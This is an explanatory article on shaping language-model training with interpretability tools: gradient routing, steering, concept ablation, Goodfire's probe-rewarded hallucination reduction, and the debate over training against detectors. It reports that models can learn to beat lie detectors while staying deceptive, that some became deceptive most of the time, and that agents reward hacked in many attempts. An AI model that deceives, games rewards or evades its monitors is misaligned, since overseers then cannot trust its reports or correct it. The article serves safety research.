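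A toy model shows how a network can still learn a behavior, though more slowly, when a developer blocks changes to one of its weights. Suppose the strength of a network's pirate speech is a + b, where a and b are weights in two different places. Both start at 0, and the target strength in training is 1, so the loss is (a + b − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent closes 40% of the gap. If the developer blocks every change to a, each step still closes 20%. After ten steps, the strength is 0.99 without the block and 0.89 with it.

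McGrath concludes that developers should not fight gradient descent. As long as the data reward pirate speech, training will produce it despite efforts to block it, so a better method ensures that the model gains nothing by learning it. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to talk like a pirate, which already accounts for the pirate speech in the examples. McGrath admires the technique but considers it open-loop, because the developer attaches the same instruction to every example, whatever that example teaches.

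### Preventative steering and concept ablation

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. In the toy model, the developer adds 1 to the pirate strength during training. The loss becomes (a + b + 1 − 1)², which is already zero when a and b are zero, so training doesn't change them. When the developer removes the added 1 after training, the network does not talk like a pirate. If the developer adds only 0.5, the network learns half of the pirate speech, and if the developer adds 2, it learns the opposite of pirate speech.

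Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, in a study of what they called persona vectors. To find the vector for sycophancy, they asked a model the same questions twice, first instructing it to be sycophantic and then to be candid. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets of answers. They did the same for "evil" and for hallucination, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

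They then fine-tuned the models on data that taught these traits, either deliberately or through wrong answers in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The distance a model moved along a vector correlated with how strongly it showed the trait afterwards, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Steering a finished model away from the trait also worked, but strong steering lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Preventative steering preserved more of the model's ability. Applying it at a single layer did not fully stop models from learning traits from the deliberate datasets, but applying it at many layers kept the traits close to their original level.

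Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues also published in 2025, deletes a concept from the activations while the model trains. In the toy model, this makes the pirate strength 0 whatever a and b are. Changing the weights then doesn't affect the loss, so its slope is zero and neither weight moves. Both are still zero when the deletion is turned off after training. Deleting part of the gradient doesn't keep both weights fixed, because changing b can still lower the loss. But ablation only blocks learning along routes that pass through the deletion, so a network with a route around it could still learn the lesson that way.

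Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They looked for directions in the model's activations, read the texts that activated each one most strongly, and chose those that seemed related to misbehaviour. Deleting these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in models with 24 and 32 billion weights. The models still learned the coding task. The method had therefore separated two lessons in the same data, which is what McGrath wants to do with arithmetic and piracy.

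When Chen and colleagues compared the two methods, concept ablation prevented evil and sycophancy but not hallucination. Both methods required someone to know which trait to look for, which is a serious limitation because the hardest side effects to prevent are the ones nobody expects. A developer could choose the vectors using a forecast like the one Bhalla and colleagues made for Dolci, and that team's steering experiments on harmful answers come close to doing this.

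### Gradient routing

Gradient routing uses the same behaviour that makes gradient deletion fail. Training puts a lesson wherever the developer allows it, so the developer can choose a place that is easy to remove. In the toy model, blocking *a* sends the whole pirate lesson to *b*, and deleting *b* after training removes the pirate speech.

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the method in October 2024. The developer labels some training examples and lets them update only a chosen part of the network, by setting their gradient to zero everywhere else. In one experiment, the team trained a small model on children's stories, confined the updates from stories about forests to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. In another, they localised knowledge of virology in a language model with about 0.7 billion weights. They also tried the method on a simple reinforcement learning task in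 which an overseer could check only some of the agent's behaviour.

Researchers found that routing works even if the developer labels only part of the relevant data. A possible reason can be seen in the toy model, where an unlabelled pirate text produces no error once b has reached 1, so it leaves a at zero even though nothing is blocking a. This effect is only partial in a real network, but it gives routing an advantage over data filtering, where the whole model can learn from every harmful document the filter misses.

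In December 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues tested this advantage directly, using an improved version of gradient routing to isolate knowledge of biology in a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more of the biology than either data filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing did, for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning also took seven times as many steps as it did after a common unlearning method. But the model had only about 250 million weights, well under a hundredth of the size of today's leading models.

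Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues applied a similar idea to memorisation in 2025. They gave each document its own set of neurons to store the exact wording of text the model saw repeatedly. Deleting those neurons removed the memorised wording and kept the general knowledge. Their largest experiments used models with about a billion weights.

Gradient routing is deliberate design in a fairly strong sense, because the developer decides in advance where a piece of knowledge will go and has good reason to expect it there. It also doesn't require interpreting a finished network. But someone must be able to label the data, and a document about viruses is much easier to recognise than one that will make a model dishonest.

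### Rewards from a probe

Goodfire's main published experiment on intentional design uses signals from inside the model to decide which behaviour to reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model hallucinate less. A program can easily check mathematics or code, but checking a claim about something like a minor historical figure requires a person or a language model that can search the web, and a long answer contains dozens of such claims.

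The team's solution was to pay for expensive checking once and train probes to imitate it. They asked Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims and looked them up on the web. The probes then learned to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. The resulting system works as follows:

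1. One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. When this probability is high enough, Gemma reconsiders the claim and chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Two more probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections.
4. During training, the score becomes part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

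The full reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score.

The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. Because the terms are multiplied, a correction that scores well on the probe but makes no sense still gets almost no reward. The team also steered the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions, because retracting a mistake is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise have done little but retract.

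The student, the copy of the model being trained, writes a correction. A frozen copy of the original model then processes that text, and the scoring probes read the frozen copy's activations. The student can therefore improve its score only by writing different text.

Goodfire's summary of the study, *Features as Rewards*, suggests some reasons why a model can make an error even when its activations contain evidence of it. A model learns from text in which people often make things up, and it needs to be able to do the same to write fiction. Post-training may also reward confident answers over hesitant ones, because checking facts is expensive. In one test, the team generated up to 256 possible corrections for each error. The corrections picked by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma picked when asked to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. The activations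 evidently contained information that the model did not use when grading.

The probes also cost less, at about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search for those steps would have cost about $344,000.

### What the 58% consists of

Goodfire evaluated the system on 999 questions that it had kept out of training. The reduction has three parts. For every 100 hallucinations that the original model would have produced:

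| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| The trained model did not make the error in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections earlier in the answer prevented later errors | 35 |
| The system corrected or retracted the error | 13 |
| The error remained | 42 |

Using the trained model without the probes gives only the first of these benefits, a 10% reduction. The largest part of the overall reduction comes from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it. A corrected claim can't lead to further errors in the answer, and having its own corrections in context may also make the model write more cautiously.

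Much of this benefit did not require training. When the team attached the probes to the original Gemma and inserted that model's corrections, the total reduction was about 31%. Training the model and choosing the best of 32 drafts for each correction added roughly 27 percentage points. Most of this gain came from training, mainly because it taught Gemma to write better corrections, and choosing among drafts contributed only slightly.

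The probes still caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about one in seven of their alarms flagged a true claim. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model properly corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, the system therefore corrected about 12, retracted 20, mishandled 24 and missed 44. A retraction counts as a success, although the reader still doesn't learn the right answer.

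The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the results. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim, the probes will learn the same mistake and Gemini will grade it as correct. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels consistent by design, and they checked samples by hand. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, so the result may be weaker on other subjects. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

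The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and in a blind comparison Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time, so it did not simply become evasive. Goodfire's report of no loss on standard benchmarks is nearly right, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. If the team used all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance.

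### When the training signal is also the check

Many safety researchers think developers should not train on interpretability signals at all, because a signal used in training may stop being trustworthy. They want to keep those signals as an independent check on the finished model, as Dario Amodei proposed in 2025.

Part of this problem is ordinary statistics. Suppose that a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 20 are dishonest, and a detector that passes every honest model but misses 2 of the dishonest ones. Discarding the models that fail leaves 82, including the 2 that it missed, and reduces the dishonest share from 20% to about 2%. But if the developer runs the same detector again as a final check, all 82 models pass, and the result provides no new information. A different detector might catch the remaining two, unless it has the same blind spot.

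Training against a detector can make the problem worse, because researchers have shown that models can learn to pass the detector while the underlying behaviour stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore calls such training "the most forbidden technique".

The hallucination experiment gives some support to Goodfire's first reply, the frozen probe. Gemini's web searches found an improvement, which they would not have done if training had only taught the model to score well on the probes. The scoring probes also worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, so training had not made them useless as monitors. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the team never saw the probes stop working, but that when they trained for longer, the model began to write nonsense, so they stopped. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen in a longer run that stayed coherent. Prasad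 and colleagues accept that more training might change the result.

Research outside Goodfire suggests that the approach works in some set-ups and fails in others. In 2025 Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, a research organisation, used a lie detector to help choose which answers to reward. Some of their models ended up giving deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Others became honest when the detector was accurate enough or a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. FAR AI published another study within days of Goodfire's, and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, acknowledged that FAR AI's new study also found set-ups in which the approach failed. These studies are better evidence about the general approach than a repeat of the hallucination experiment would be, because they test deception, which worries critics more than hallucination does.

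Hallucination is unusually well suited to this kind of training because developers can check with a web search whether the model has improved. They cannot look up whether a model is concealing its aims, which is why they want to read its activations. Goodfire accepts this distinction. Balsam said that he would not currently recommend using these methods to make a model less deceptive, and that there may be purposes for which developers should never use them.

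McGrath's other reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to run on every example, so they need to take little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test happens once, so it can use slower, more thorough tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model. This would help to the extent that the tools make different mistakes. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He calls the proposed solutions hypothetical, and no published experiment yet shows that a separate set of tools stays reliable after heavy training on the first set.

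Critics also dispute whether choosing among parts of a gradient avoids the problem. In the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*, one commenter argues that it would only if researchers could identify and correctly interpret every part, which they can't. This standard is too strict as a condition for any benefit, since concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment with a hand-picked set of directions, but it is more reasonable as a condition for trusting a model's safety to the method. Another commenter gives a qualified defence based on human compassion. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so part of the brain's reward system seems to respond to beliefs, yet compassion lasts for life. The example suggests that a reward based on internal states can be stable, but it doesn't show how to build one.

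The two sides agree more about current practice than this dispute suggests. McGrath said in March that nobody should yet use intentional design to train the most capable models. He first wants evidence from auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it. If auditors do worse on models trained with these methods, the critics' fears are justified.

### What frontier developers use

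Leading AI companies already read their models' activations, but mostly for monitoring. In January 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their research had helped the company deploy probes that detect misuse of Gemini. Such a probe can raise an alarm or stop an answer without changing the model's weights.

Monitoring a training run is a step toward shaping it. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* described probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers tested three leading open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The probes detected some cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

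A developer can use such probes to find a faulty task, such as one that is impossible to complete honestly, and repair it before training continues. The repair changes what the model learns, but the probe's reading is never part of the reward. The probe could still become a less reliable check, because a developer who keeps adjusting tasks until the alarms stop is also selecting for models that don't trigger it. A few dozen such decisions select for those models far less strongly than thousands of automatic updates would. Goodfire described using these probes to prevent models from learning to cheat as ongoing research.

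In November 2026, Goodfire began working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists it as one of four outside groups that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", according to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

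OpenAI can use Goodfire's readings for monitoring and debugging without training on them. "Alignment" could include training on them, but the passage does not mention it, and no leading developer appears to have reported training a released model on such a signal. The arrangement is therefore evidence that OpenAI finds interpretability useful for diagnosis, but not yet evidence that intentional design works on its models.

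It is also weak evidence of independent oversight. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, although he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme as a whole appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers.

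Goodfire has a large financial interest in how people judge this research. Early in 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its contracts start at more than a million dollars. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Goodfire, which the article describes as backed by OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, reportedly turned OpenAI down.

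Balsam argues that Goodfire's commercial interests also encourage caution. The company sells probes that monitor models in use, so a training method that made models unreadable would ruin one of its products. That gives Goodfire a reason to check that its probes still work, but customers and regulators would still need an independent check.
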